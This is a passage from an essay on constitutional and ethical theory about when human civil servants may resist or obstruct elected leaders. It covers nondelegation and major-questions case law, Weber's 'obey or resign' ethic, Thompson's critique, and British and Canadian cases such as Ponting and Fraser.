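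California's constitution forbids state agencies to refuse to enforce a statute as unconstitutional unless an appellate court has already found it so. In 2004 the state's supreme court ruled that San Francisco officials had no authority to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples merely because they thought the statute prohibiting such marriages was unconstitutional, and it declared about 4,000 marriages void. Four years later, the same court struck the statute down. The officials had read the constitution correctly, but the court was still right to deny them the power to act on their reading alone, since a clerk with a worse reading would have had the same power. The 2004 ruling nonetheless deprived thousands of couples of marriages to which, by the court's later reasoning, they had been entitled.

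## Whether the administrative state is itself constitutional

The defences of official resistance in the previous sections assume that agencies hold their powers lawfully. Some critics deny this and object to the whole administrative state, meaning the agencies that write binding rules, investigate breaches and decide cases under broad statutes. They argue that if Congress could not lawfully give agencies such power, agency staff have no legitimate position from which to resist an elected leader. This objection goes further than the usurpation argument because it applies even to an official who follows the agency's statute exactly.

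### Hamburger and the king's prerogative

The most ambitious version comes from a law professor at Columbia University, Philip Hamburger, in *Is Administrative Law Unlawful?* (2014). The argument is mainly historical:

1. English kings claimed an absolute prerogative, a power to bind their subjects by edict without going through Parliament or the ordinary courts.
2. The English developed constitutional law largely to stop this. In 1610, for example, judges advised that James I could not make law by proclamation.
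3. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and judicial power to the courts. The federal government may therefore restrict people's liberty only through an act of Congress or the judgment of a court.
4. Agencies restrict people's liberty through rules and rulings of their own.
5. Agency power is therefore a return of the old prerogative, and unlawful.

Defenders of administrative agencies often say that they are a response to modern conditions, which the framers could not have foreseen and so could not have prohibited. Philip Hamburger answers in a Columbia Law School interview, *Professor Philip Hamburger's Indictment of the Administrative State* (2017), that only the name is new. According to Law & Liberty's *From Prerogative to Administrative Power*, the one real difference between royal prerogative and administrative power is that a bureaucracy now holds the power instead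 of a king.

Hamburger objects to agency rules and rulings that bind private people, but he accepts that the executive may direct its own officers and hand out benefits.

Critics think the comparison with kings is poor. Administrative Law Matters' *Hamburger's "Is Administrative Law Unlawful?" (With Spoilers!)* points out that the Stuarts did not have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act or satisfy a federal appeals court. Agencies also get their power from statutes that Congress can repeal, while James I claimed to need no statute. Paul Craig, a legal scholar at Oxford, also disputes the history, arguing that Parliament had long let administrative bodies make rules and decide cases. Hamburger (2016), in *Early Prerogative*, replies that the English and Americans could develop an ideal against such power without always living up to it. That may be so, but the more often they fell short,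 the harder it is to show that the framers meant the ideal as a strict rule.

### Pestritto and the Progressives

In *Government by the Unelected* (2025), R. J. Pestritto, a senior fellow at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, blames more recent reformers. He starts from the Declaration of Independence's principle that just government needs the consent of the governed. In the 1880s Woodrow Wilson argued that trained experts should run much of national administration, most of which he considered "altogether outside of politics". Theodore Roosevelt brought similar ideas into his 1912 presidential campaign.

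On Pestritto's account, the Progressives needed Congress to hand policy decisions to agencies and each agency to combine the work of legislator, prosecutor and judge. They also wanted administrators free of the president's control. From the 1930s the Supreme Court allowed all of this. As an example of the result, Pestritto quotes the legal scholar Gary Lawson on the Federal Trade Commission, which can write a rule, investigate a breach of it, issue the complaint and hear the case.

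This is a fair account of what Wilson wanted, but a weaker one of how voters lost control, because elected Congresses and presidents enacted the statutes. Pestritto's recent examples of rule by bureaucracy include vaccine mandates, student loan forgiveness and a ban on evictions. Presidents wanted those policies, so they are examples of presidents bypassing Congress rather than officials bypassing presidents.

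### The "intelligible principle" test

The legal form of the objection is the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to the executive. Every statute leaves some discretion to the people who carry it out, so courts have to decide when that discretion becomes lawmaking. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority, and must give more guidance when it grants more power. The Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

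The Universal Service Fund is a good example of the test. In 1996 Congress required telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate. It told the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" for the purpose, and each quarter the FCC calculates:

contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the companies' projected revenue

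In the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2 percent. A company with $1 million in contributing revenue therefore owed $252,000, which it could pass on to its customers.

The non-profit Consumers' Research sued, arguing that Congress had let the FCC set a tax. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the scheme by 6 to 3. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, read "sufficient" to mean that the FCC may collect neither less nor more than the programmes need. The statute also limits those needs by requiring that a subsidised service be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already in use by a substantial majority of residential customers. The challengers wanted a numerical limit instead. Kagan replied that Congress could meet that demand by capping the charge at $5 trillion, which would not constrain the FCC in practice.

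Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, objected that the FCC decides which programmes to fund as well as how much to charge. The FCC had long said that it must consider the statutory criteria but need not find that a service meets all of them, and Congress had also let it add its own principles. On that reading, the FCC can raise the ceiling on its charges by choosing to fund more. The majority answered that the criteria are mandatory. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how tightly this statute binds the FCC. Both accept that a larger power needs firmer limits. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, suggests that lower courts may develop this principle.

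### The revival and its limits

Six years earlier the Court had seemed ready to abandon the test. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a statute that let the attorney general decide whether people convicted before a sex-offender registration law had to register. The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* recounts that only four justices supported the test, while Gorsuch argued in dissent that it was too weak and had no constitutional foundation. Gorsuch dissented again in 2025, still asking for guides beyond the test, according to Howe and Shemtob (2025) in *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies*.

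The Court has instead restricted agencies by changing how judges read statutes. From 1984, under *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The original case concerned whether a "stationary source" of pollution meant a whole factory or each device inside it, which Congress had not specified. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to decide such questions for themselves. But it based the ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, so Congress might be able to restore deference by amending that act.

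The other change is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Congress can still grant such a power, but the executive cannot infer it from vague wording.

In February 2026 this approach was applied to a president's own orders. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on imports from all trading partners. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods was 145 percent. He relied on a 1977 statute that lets presidents "regulate" imports during an emergency. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that the power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. No earlier president had used the statute for tariffs.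 When Congress gives presidents tariff powers, it uses words such as "duty" and limits those powers, in one case to 15 percent for 150 days.

The case belongs to a series in which the Court rejected a large claim based on general wording.

| Case | Wording in the statute | Power the executive claimed | President who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Suspending evictions | Trump, then Biden |
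| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | A vaccine mandate covering 84 million people | Biden |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | Moving the country's power plants away from coal | Obama |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "Waive or modify" student aid rules | Cancelling $430 billion of student debt | Biden |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | "Regulate" imports | Tariffs of any size on any country | Trump |

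The future of the major questions doctrine is far from settled after the tariff ruling, according to Del Terzo's *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes three camps on the Court. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough, and Gorsuch complained that they had read equally broad wording generously when Biden's agencies relied on it. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, who had applied the doctrine against Biden, dissented, partly because they would not apply it to foreign affairs. Thomas alone argued that Congress may hand over most of its powers outright, but not the power to set rules for depriving people of life, liberty or property.

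### Delegation at the founding

Both the call for a stricter test and Pestritto's account of a Progressive break with the past depend on what early Americans believed about delegation. In *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), the law professors Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argue that the founding era had no nondelegation doctrine. In their view, people then thought a legislature could not permanently give away its power, but could authorise others to make rules as long as it could take that authority back.

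Early statutes give defenders of broad delegation plenty of support. Kavanaugh lists several in a separate opinion in *Consumers' Research*. In 1790 Congress let three officials grant patents for inventions they considered "sufficiently useful and important", and let the president write the rules for trade with Indian tribes. In 1794 it allowed the president to impose embargoes whenever he thought public safety required them. A 1798 act let federal tax commissioners change property valuations "as shall appear to be just and equitable".

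Ilan Wurman, another law professor, replies in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) that early politicians did argue as though such a doctrine existed. He also thinks that many of the early delegations covered only details, or matters such as foreign relations and public benefits, where the executive had more freedom. In the Second Congress, the House rejected a proposal to let the president choose postal routes after members objected that this was Congress's job. Gorsuch relies on the same debate in the tariff case. But members also had an interest in which towns got a post road, so their motives are hard to separate. The act that followed still gave the postmaster general some discretion over routes. In 1798 four members made a similar objection to a bill letting the president raise an army of up to 10,000 men, but Congress passed it.

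The evidence suggests that many early Americans believed in some limit on delegation, as Wurman says, but that this limit restrained Congress very little. The 1798 tax is especially hard to reconcile with a strict doctrine, because it let officials adjust the domestic taxes that private citizens owed. The nondelegation objection fails if Mortenson and Bagley are right, and even if Wurman is right, its supporters still have to show which modern statutes delegate too much.

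### Whether presidential control cures the defect

Many critics of the administrative state would keep the agencies but put the president firmly in charge of them. Kavanaugh stated this view clearly in a 2025 opinion. The president directs the executive agencies, so a power that Congress gives to one of them is in practice given to an elected president. Independent agencies are the exception, and Kavanaugh suggested either making their heads removable at will or applying a stricter nondelegation test to them, perhaps by requiring Congress to approve their rules. A year later, in *Slaughter*, the Court chose at-will removal.

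Presidential control of agencies answers a complaint about accountability, but Hamburger's complaint is about who may make binding rules. A president's order does not turn a rule that Congress never made into an act of Congress. The comparison with James I even counts against presidential control as a remedy, because James issued his proclamations as a single ruler. A summary of Hamburger's case on the conservative blog Power Line likens those proclamations to "executive orders or administrative rules". A president differs greatly from a king in having to win elections, but winning one does not confer the powers of Congress.

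Kavanaugh can reply that when a statute contains an intelligible principle, Congress has given away no legislative power and the president is carrying out the law. That is as good a defence of the agency as of the president, and it leaves no defect for presidential control to cure. The staff hold their posts lawfully if the statute is valid, and if it is invalid, the president has no authority under it to direct their work.

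For this reason, the objection may favour Congress more than the president. Gorsuch ended his opinion in the tariff case by defending the slowness of legislation, which draws on all the people's representatives and not just "one faction or man". Pestritto also says it would be "far better" if Congress restored popular government itself, and he turns to the president because Congress seems unlikely to act. That may be realistic, but Congress's neglect does not transfer its powers to either the president or career officials.

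### What this means for an official with an order

The objection has most force when a leader orders an agency to give up power. Staff who stall the repeal of a rule that Congress never authorised are prolonging a policy that neither Congress nor the president supports. But when the leader claims the doubtful power, the objection supports the official who resists. A customs officer who refused to collect the emergency tariffs in 2025 would have been right about the law, as the Court later read it. At the time, though, the officer would have faced something like Order C. Four appeals judges thought the tariffs lawful, and three justices later did too.

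The objection also does little to help the leader of the benefits agency. Paying benefits restricts nobody's liberty, so Hamburger's argument barely applies. A strict nondelegation test, if it covered benefits at all, would cast doubt on the leader's own position under Orders A and B, where the statute lets the leader choose who gets paid and gives no guidance. Order D involves no delegated discretion, so the objection does not apply to an official who keeps paying.

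## The duty to carry out decisions or resign

No statute forbids Order B, the gravely unjust benefits cut. The traditional advice to an official who opposes it is to argue against it before the leader decides, and then either carry it out or resign. This view, called the ethic of office, holds that officials owe their duties to the post and may not stay in it while stalling a lawful decision.

### Weber on the official's honour

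The classic statement of this duty is *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in Munich in January 1919. Weber argues that a civil servant's honour lies in the ability to carry out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". The official may object first but must obey if the superior insists. Weber thought the whole apparatus of government would collapse without this self-denial. A political leader's honour lies instead in a personal responsibility that the leader may not pass to anyone else.

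Weber had made the same argument during the war, in an essay on parliament and government in Germany. In *Political Writings*, he says that officials do more than routine work. He argues that they make independent decisions and need initiative, and that they differ from politicians mainly in the kind of responsibility they bear. He discusses resignation in the same passage, but as a politician's duty. He says that a leader who can't tell a monarch or the people "give me this instruction or I resign" is merely clinging to office.

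Weber's official objects and then obeys. Later writers added the option of resigning, which produced the familiar formula "obey or resign." The passage does not limit obedience to lawful orders, although in Weber's wider account of modern administration, legal rules bind superiors as well as subordinates.

Weber believed that since Bismarck's fall in 1890, men with the mentality of officials had been governing Germany badly, and that parliament was too weak to control them. His remedy was stronger politicians. He was not asking what officials should do if a strong politician turned against the constitution, which is the problem that troubles people now.

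### The argument and du Gay's defence

As its modern defenders use it, the ethic of office rests on an argument with four premises:

1. In a democracy, the person who makes a decision should be someone the voters can hold to account, directly or through parliament.
2. Officials can put their knowledge and objections to that person beforehand, so the decision can benefit from their expertise without being theirs.
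3. An official who obstructs the decision afterwards replaces it with one for which nobody answers to the voters.
4. Officials took their jobs voluntarily and can give them up.

Officials who oppose a lawful decision must therefore carry it out or leave.

The sociologist Paul du Gay has defended this ethic for more than twenty years, mainly against the charge that it asks officials to stop being moral agents. In *The Bureaucratic Vocation* (2020), he replies that setting aside one's own enthusiasms is a difficult moral achievement that takes training. It also protects the public. For example, a benefits claimant gets paid under the rules whether or not the clerk approves of how the claimant lives.

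Holding an office in this sense differs from being loyal to a leader. Du Gay uses the historian Jane Caplan's work on the German civil service to answer Zygmunt Bauman, who saw the Holocaust as a product of bureaucratic habits. The Nazis despised those habits. When they took power in the state of Oldenburg in 1932, they froze most appointments and promotions, forced some officials out and replaced them with party members. Hermann Neef, who led the Nazi organisation for civil servants, compared the official to a Germanic vassal, bound to his leader for life and death. This is good evidence that the ethic of office differs from personal loyalty, but weaker evidence that the ethic protects anyone, since many officials disliked the breaches of procedure and went on working.

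Du Gay's British example bears on the second premise. Before the Iraq war, Tony Blair's government did much of its business informally. The prime minister's chief of staff told one inquiry that only three of an average of seventeen daily meetings in Downing Street had minutes. Another inquiry found that officials had written excellent papers on Iraq that the Cabinet never discussed. If ministers don't consider officials' advice before a decision, officials can hardly owe them silence afterwards in return for a hearing.

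The ethic also has a practical justification, even for officials who are sure they are right. An article from the American Foreign Service Association warns diplomats that if they make their work depend on agreeing with a policy, new leaders will reasonably want to check their opinions before trusting them. Governments would then go back to hiring for loyalty. Schedule Policy/Career suggests that the warning is realistic, though a leader who wants loyalists may hire them however officials behave.

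In 2018 an unnamed official in the Trump administration wrote in the *New York Times* that he and others were working to frustrate parts of the president's agenda. A Lawfare commentary objected that, instead of choosing between serving and leaving, the writer had chosen "to serve unfaithfully". The writer turned out to be Miles Taylor, a political appointee at the Department of Homeland Security. His position makes his conduct harder to defend, because an appointee has even less claim than a career official to independence from the president.

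Britain's civil service rules embody this ethic, but how much it demands after a decision is less clear than "as if convinced" implies. *No! Minister*, a British discussion of the profession, suggests that officials must carry out decisions energetically, even though ministers can't expect them to be enthusiastic. By that standard, an official who takes six months to do six days' work has broken the duty, even without refusing anything.

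For du Gay, the ethic involves more than following orders, because duties of office can conflict and the authorities who impose them can contradict one another. Officials should then ask what their post requires of them rather than what they would personally prefer. That is the right question for Order C, where an official has a duty both to follow instructions and to apply the statute. But du Gay reasons case by case and does not rank the duties, so two conscientious officials could still reach opposite answers.

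In *Resisting illiberalism*, Bauer (2026) raises the more basic objection that the ethic of carrying out decisions or resigning assumes stable institutions and principled leaders. If an elected government sets out to dismantle the constitutional order, neutral officials will help it. Bauer, a scholar of public administration, turns instead to the philosopher Hegel, who saw civil servants as a "universal class" trained to serve the general interest. On this reading, their loyalty to the state could justify collective resistance when rulers use the state for a faction. Bauer admits that Hegel had no theory of resistance, and wants any resistance by officials to stay within constitutional limits and be open to review afterwards.

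The complaint is serious, because a government can do a lot of damage through steps that are each lawful. The remedy is less convincing, because calling officials a universal class assumes that they know the general interest better than the winners of elections do, which their critics deny.

### Friedrich and Finer

Two political scientists had already argued in 1940 and 1941 about whether conscience or control keeps officials responsible. Carl Friedrich, a German-born professor at Harvard, thought that elected politicians could no longer supervise officials closely enough, because legislators can't foresee technical problems and officials make policy as they carry it out. He called officials responsible if they respond to technical knowledge and to popular sentiment. Other experts can judge whether they have met the technical standard, much as scientists judge each other's work. Training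 and professional standards therefore have to draw out responsible conduct, because orders and punishments are not enough to ensure it.

Herman Finer, who had taught at the London School of Economics, replied that Friedrich was confusing two meanings of responsibility. It can mean being accountable to someone else for something, or feeling an inner obligation without having to answer to anyone. Finer wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as was technically feasible. He accepted that the public might want foolish things, but thought it was entitled to them and could learn from the results. He also warned that officials might do wrong with a clear conscience.

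Friedrich and Finer were partly arguing about different situations. Friedrich was right that no minister can specify how a caseworker should handle each claim, and that caseworkers must rely mostly on their own standards. Norton Long, in *Bureaucracy and Constitutionalism*, mocked the opposite view for treating administrators like Aristotle's slave, who can receive the commands of reason but cannot reason. Yet once a leader has considered the benefits cut and ordered it, the supervision Friedrich thought impractical has taken place, so his argument doesn't show that professional judgment should prevail. Finer's argument doesn't settle every case either, because American officials answer to both a legislature and a president, and the Z in his formula may be two authorities that disagree.

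### Thompson's objections

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, published the most influential criticism of the ethic in 1985. *The Possibility of Administrative Ethics* examines two ideas that would each leave little place for ethics in officials' work. Under the "ethic of neutrality", officials should follow the organisation's decisions rather than their own moral principles. Under the "ethic of structure", responsibility for what the organisation does belongs to the organisation rather than to the individuals in it.

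Thompson's first objection to neutrality is that it greatly understates how much discretion officials have. They draft the options, choose which problems reach the leader and fill the gaps in instructions. If everyone pretends that officials only follow orders, citizens will not think to hold them to account for those choices.

He then argues against the idea that officials who stay have consented. Many would lose pensions and seniority, have skills that private employers don't need, and have families to support. Senior people can leave more easily, but their next job may depend on a reputation as team players. Policies also tend to develop in small steps, so someone who accepted the first cut to a programme will find it hard to say why the fourth, which is no larger, is worth resigning over. These points refute the claim that staying implies agreement, but they are weaker against the claim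 that an official who stays should do the work, because a job can be hard to leave and still carry duties.

Thompson's most important objection is that resignation is too narrow an outlet. The ethic of neutrality rules out every kind of opposition from within after a final decision, so it can't help anyone tell the tolerable kinds from the dangerous ones. He distinguishes four:

- Officials protest inside the organisation but still help carry out the policy, or ask for other work.
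- They protest outside it, with their superiors' knowledge, while otherwise doing their jobs. Most of the 65 Justice Department lawyers who objected in 1969 to delays in desegregating Mississippi's schools did this.
- They openly obstruct the policy, for example by withholding expertise that it needs.
- They obstruct it secretly, most often by leaking.

Officials who oppose elected leaders have to show the public that they are defending principles all citizens could endorse, not imposing their own conscience. For the more drastic kinds of opposition, Thompson starts from the usual tests for civil disobedience. The dissenter should act publicly and without violence, appeal to shared principles, oppose a substantial injustice and try the normal channels first. He suspects that requiring officials to act publicly may be too strict in extreme cases, since it could suppress valuable criticism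 of the government.

That exception makes sense for some leaks but much less sense for secret delay. Thompson puts the two in the same category, although they have opposite effects on what the public knows.

The ethic of structure starts from the fact that no one person causes what a large agency does. One employee at the benefits agency compiles the list of recipients, another changes the payment system and a third sends the letters. If any of them refused, somebody else would do their task. Thompson replies that responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. If ten thugs beat an old man to death, each is guilty of more than a tenth of a murder, even if no single blow would have killed him. By the same reasoning, an official who joins forty colleagues in quietly slowing a lawful programme can't disclaim responsibility for the effect on people who needed it.

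Robert Roberts, a scholar of public administration, still uses Thompson's label "ethic of neutrality" for the rule that officials carry out their orders or quit. He argues that the discipline should teach public servants to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of dissent.

A case from Oklahoma shows a middle ground between obeying and resigning. *Guerrilla Statesmanship* (Newswander, 2015) describes a police detective, Dennis Dill, who doubted that the main suspect in a double murder was guilty. His superiors told him to drop his alternative theory. He refused to write a report that he thought was false, and the department demoted him to patrol officer. After he wrote to the police chief about evidence that might clear the suspect, the department changed his days off. In 1998 a federal appeals court accepted his claim that this punishment violated his freedom of speech.

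Dill neither obeyed nor resigned, and he hid nothing from the people who could overrule him. If he had simply resigned, prosecutors might have been less likely to hear about the evidence. But the law now gives people in his position less protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

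### Positions that allow officials more

Arthur Applbaum, another Harvard philosopher, asks in *Democratic Legitimacy and Official Discretion* (1992) when officials who disagree with their political superiors may use their discretion to pursue their own view of good policy. His answer depends, roughly, on whether the official has reasons that people with different political views could not reasonably reject, which excludes mere preference, and on how legitimate the superior's mandate is. The mandate matters because higher rank does not guarantee that a decision has democratic authority.

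Elections exist to settle ordinary disagreements like the one over Order A, so an official would struggle to meet either condition. Order B is a closer case. An official might well have reasons against causing hunger that nobody could reasonably reject, but the mandate is sound if the election was fair and the legislature knowingly gave the leader this choice. The mandate would be less sound if the leader had got the power by deceiving the legislature about how it would be used. The problem is that the official judges whether both conditions are met and has an interest in the answers.

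The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath gives officials a fixed set of principles instead. Heath (2020), in *The Machinery of Government*, points out that most liberal democracies make their central bank as independent as their supreme court, although democratic theory has little to say about why officials may hold such power. In a French review of the book, Verret-Hamelin (2021), in *La vocation libérale du bureaucrate*, explains that Heath models the Westminster system, where elections give legitimacy to the legislature but not directly to permanent officials. Their authority comes from upholding three liberal principles:

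- Efficiency, in the economist Vilfredo Pareto's sense. A change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.
- Equality, in the thin form that the rule of law requires. Officials should be consistent and predictable, and should not treat people arbitrarily.
- Liberty. The state should not coerce people for their own good, though it may nudge them away from predictable, irrational mistakes.

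Heath keeps the list short because citizens disagree about anything more ambitious. He defends cost–benefit analysis as a way to apply the first principle without judging whose preferences are worthier. He would let officials adjust it, for example by giving more weight to poor people, who can't pay much for what they need. Verret-Hamelin objects that the method still takes preferences as given and neglects future generations.

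Oddly, Heath's principles give officials a firmer objection to Order A, which is foolish, than to Order B, which is cruel. If Order A really costs more in emergency care than it saves, cancelling it could leave both taxpayers and recipients better off, so efficiency counts clearly against it. Order B takes from recipients and gives to taxpayers, so it can't be ruled out by Pareto's test, and a cut that treats all recipients alike may satisfy the thin version of equality. The principles sensibly limit how officials use the discretion a leader has left them, but they will disappoint anyone who wants officials to be free to stop injustice.

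Even if the theory is used only to guide discretion, one can object to who chose its principles. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Chiara Cordelli's *The Privatized State*, argues that officials who make policy can impose their will on others just as private contractors can. When they do, following a liberal principle does not change that for the people affected.

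Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti deal more directly with officials who judge their own case. In *Political Corruption* (2021), they describe a public institution as a set of connected offices, each with powers that come with a mandate. Office-holders owe one another an account of how they use those powers, and must be able to show that their reasons fit the mandate. Because the leader also holds an office, leaders and subordinates owe this duty to each other.

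This view explains why stalling Order A is wrong better than a simple appeal to hierarchy does. An official who stalls has to lie when a colleague asks why the work is late. The view also gives subordinates a standing to challenge superiors that Weber's account lacks. A benefits official could demand to know how a cut serves the purposes of the statute, and could report a leader who was using the agency to reward donors. But the official may not overrule a leader whose answer fits the mandate, and must then carry out the order or resign.

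### Resigning or staying

Resignation has a major advantage over resistance from within because it takes no decision away from the leader. An official who resigns and explains why warns voters and leaves them to act on the warning. The warning is also more believable than a leak because the official gave up a job to make it.

Resigning also ends the official's own part in the wrong. Moral philosophers have long debated whether that matters if the wrong continues. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and hears of a job in a laboratory that makes them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take it. If only results count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do. The recipients under Order B might still prefer an official who cared less about avoiding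 a personal part in the wrong. Someone who stays may be able to give them the longest notice the rules allow and make sure they hear about other help, without stalling the order.

The belief that staying will prevent something worse can keep officials in their posts for too long. James Thomson, who worked on Asian policy under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1968 about an "effectiveness trap" among officials with doubts about Vietnam. They kept quiet on one decision to preserve their influence over the next, and then kept quiet on that one too. Officials who stay for this reason should be able to say what they have prevented.

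Steve Walker, a senior American diplomat, described a well-documented case from the Bosnian war in an article on the ethics of resignation. In April 1993 twelve State Department officers sent Secretary of State Warren Christopher a formal dissent, urging more help for the Bosnian Muslims. Christopher met them, but the policy did not change. Three officials resigned that August. The last was the Croatia desk officer, Stephen Walker, who is not related to the article's author. He believed the United States was tolerating genocide, but at first he stayed on after his two colleagues left, because diplomats accept from their first day that they may have to defend policies they oppose.

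He changed his mind for two reasons. Superiors suspected his office of leaking and shut it out of policymaking, which left him without influence. Then, on 20 August, a senior official told him that Washington would privately press the Bosnian Muslims to accept a partition plan drafted by the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević. He resigned three days later. He had ruled out leaking because he had sworn to protect classified information.

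The article applies a test from the ethicist Patrick Dobel, who asks officials to weigh their legal duties, their moral responsibility and their effectiveness. Dobel thinks they should stay while they can still do some good, and resign once their superiors ignore them and their presence only contributes to the harm. By that test, the desk officer left at the right time. He was fairly modest about the result, calling it a chance to make "a little bit of difference". NATO did not begin its sustained bombing of Bosnian Serb forces until August 1995, after the massacre at Srebrenica.

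Leaders can make objectors ineffective simply by excluding them, and a conscientious official who applies Dobel's test will then conclude that it is time to resign. The leaders with the most to hide have the best reason to do this, and each departure leaves the remaining staff a little more willing to go along. A leader who wants a more compliant agency may find quiet resignations easier than dismissals.

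An official who objects to Order B therefore has no general duty to resign, as long as he or she either does the work or openly refuses it and accepts the penalty. Staying to sabotage the order in secret is still unacceptable. Under Order D, where the law supports the official, resigning could put someone willing to stop the payments in charge of them.

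## Civil service impartiality in Westminster systems

The working rules for officials in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand require them to carry out lawful decisions or resign. All four countries have Westminster systems, or parliamentary governments on the British model, and share an understanding that scholars call the Westminster bargain. Under it, officials serve every government equally well, advise it frankly in private and stay out of public argument. In return, officials keep their jobs when the government changes, and ministers take the credit and blame for what the department does and answer for it to parliament.

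The usurpation argument is stronger in Westminster systems than in Washington, because the government depends on the House of Commons for its survival, so officials rarely face two elected authorities that disagree. English law usually treats an official's decision as the minister's own. Yong, a public lawyer at Durham University, objects in *Bureaucracy and Distrust* (2025) that this obscures how much officials decide, because ministers' instructions are seldom specific enough to settle the details. But Yong agrees that officials' first duty is to the government in office.

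### From patronage to the Ponting trial

In the early nineteenth century, British politicians filled many government posts through patronage. Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan recommended in 1854 that the government recruit a permanent service on merit. A commission to oversee recruitment followed, but competitive examination did not become the main way to enter the service for another 15 years, according to the Civil Service's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015).

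In *Permanent Civil Servants and temporary politicians* (1970), Sir William Armstrong, then head of the civil service, saw "something of a paradox" in the same people being both the permanent service of the state and the servants of whichever administration holds power. Usually nobody has to choose between the two roles, but in 1985 a jury had to consider whether they could conflict.

Clive Ponting, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, anonymously posted two documents to Tam Dalyell, an opposition MP, about the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*. A British submarine had sunk the ship during the Falklands War of 1982, killing 323 people. Ministers had given Parliament inaccurate accounts of the sinking, and Ponting believed they were about to mislead a committee as well. Prosecutors charged him under the Official Secrets Act 1911, which allowed disclosure by an official who had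 a duty "in the interest of the State" to pass the information to the recipient. Ponting argued that he had such a duty to tell an MP. The judge directed the jury that the interest of the state meant the policies of the government of the day, which left Ponting with almost no defence, but the jury acquitted him.

Juries give no reasons, so the verdict settled no point of law, and in 1989 Parliament replaced the section that contained the defence. Ponting's best argument is that ministers have authority over officials because they answer to Parliament, so a minister who deceives Parliament damages the source of that authority. This argument doesn't really depend on the state having interests of its own, and it makes a leak to an MP easier to defend than a leak meant to stop a policy. Even so, sending the documents anonymously was a poor substitute for raising an objection that his superiors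 could answer.

### The Armstrong Memorandum

Fifteen days after the acquittal, the government replied with a note on officials' duties by Sir Robert Armstrong, the cabinet secretary (reproduced in full in Hansard, 1985). Armstrong wrote that the civil service has "no constitutional personality or responsibility separate from the duly elected Government of the day". He also wrote that, for practical purposes, the Crown that officials serve is that government.

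Armstrong told officials to give ministers all the relevant information, including what they would rather not hear. Once ministers have decided, officials must carry out the decision "with precisely the same energy and good will ...". Officials breach their duty if they delay a decision merely because they disagree with it, or leak information to frustrate it. An official who thinks an order clearly unlawful should report it and get legal advice. An official who faces "a fundamental issue of conscience" may take it as far as the head of the service, but must then comply or resign, and must keep the government's confidences even after leaving.

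The belief in a higher loyalty survived the memorandum. In 2019 a statute required Boris Johnson, in certain circumstances, to ask the European Union to postpone Brexit. Yong retells a journalist's account in which Johnson and his adviser Dominic Cummings talked of ignoring the statute and barricading themselves in Downing Street. Helen MacNamara, a senior official, told them that the police would not protect them, because "We all work for the Queen." Johnson then sent the letter requesting a postponement. MacNamara didn't need to invoke the Queen, because Johnson was proposing a version of Order D and the statute was enough reason to refuse. The episode also doesn't show that officials reliably guard the constitution. Yong points out that senior officials had helped to reassure the Palace about Johnson's suspension of Parliament that autumn, which the Supreme Court then found unlawful.

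### Public criticism in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada considered a related problem in the same year. Neil Fraser, a supervisor in the federal tax department, had campaigned in the press and on the radio against compulsory metrication and then against the government's plans for a constitutional charter of rights. Neither subject had much to do with tax. The department suspended him, then dismissed him when he continued.

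In *Fraser v. Public Service Staff Relations Board* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld Neil Fraser's dismissal but rejected the idea that officials must always keep quiet. Chief Justice Brian Dickson wrote that officials owe loyalty to the government of Canada, not to the party in power. They may publicly oppose a policy if the government is acting illegally, if the policy endangers life, health or safety, or if their criticism doesn't affect their ability to do the job or the public's perception of that ability. A provincial clerk could, for example, join a Sunday protest about day care. Fraser had gone too far because his attacks were so sustained and visible that the public might doubt his impartiality.

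Fraser had not strictly resisted anything, since he did not stop any order from taking effect. The decision matters because it makes impartiality partly a question of appearances. Appearances are a reasonable concern in a tax office, but the test can also penalise officials who do their work well, and it gives them little warning of what it prohibits.

### The Civil Service Code

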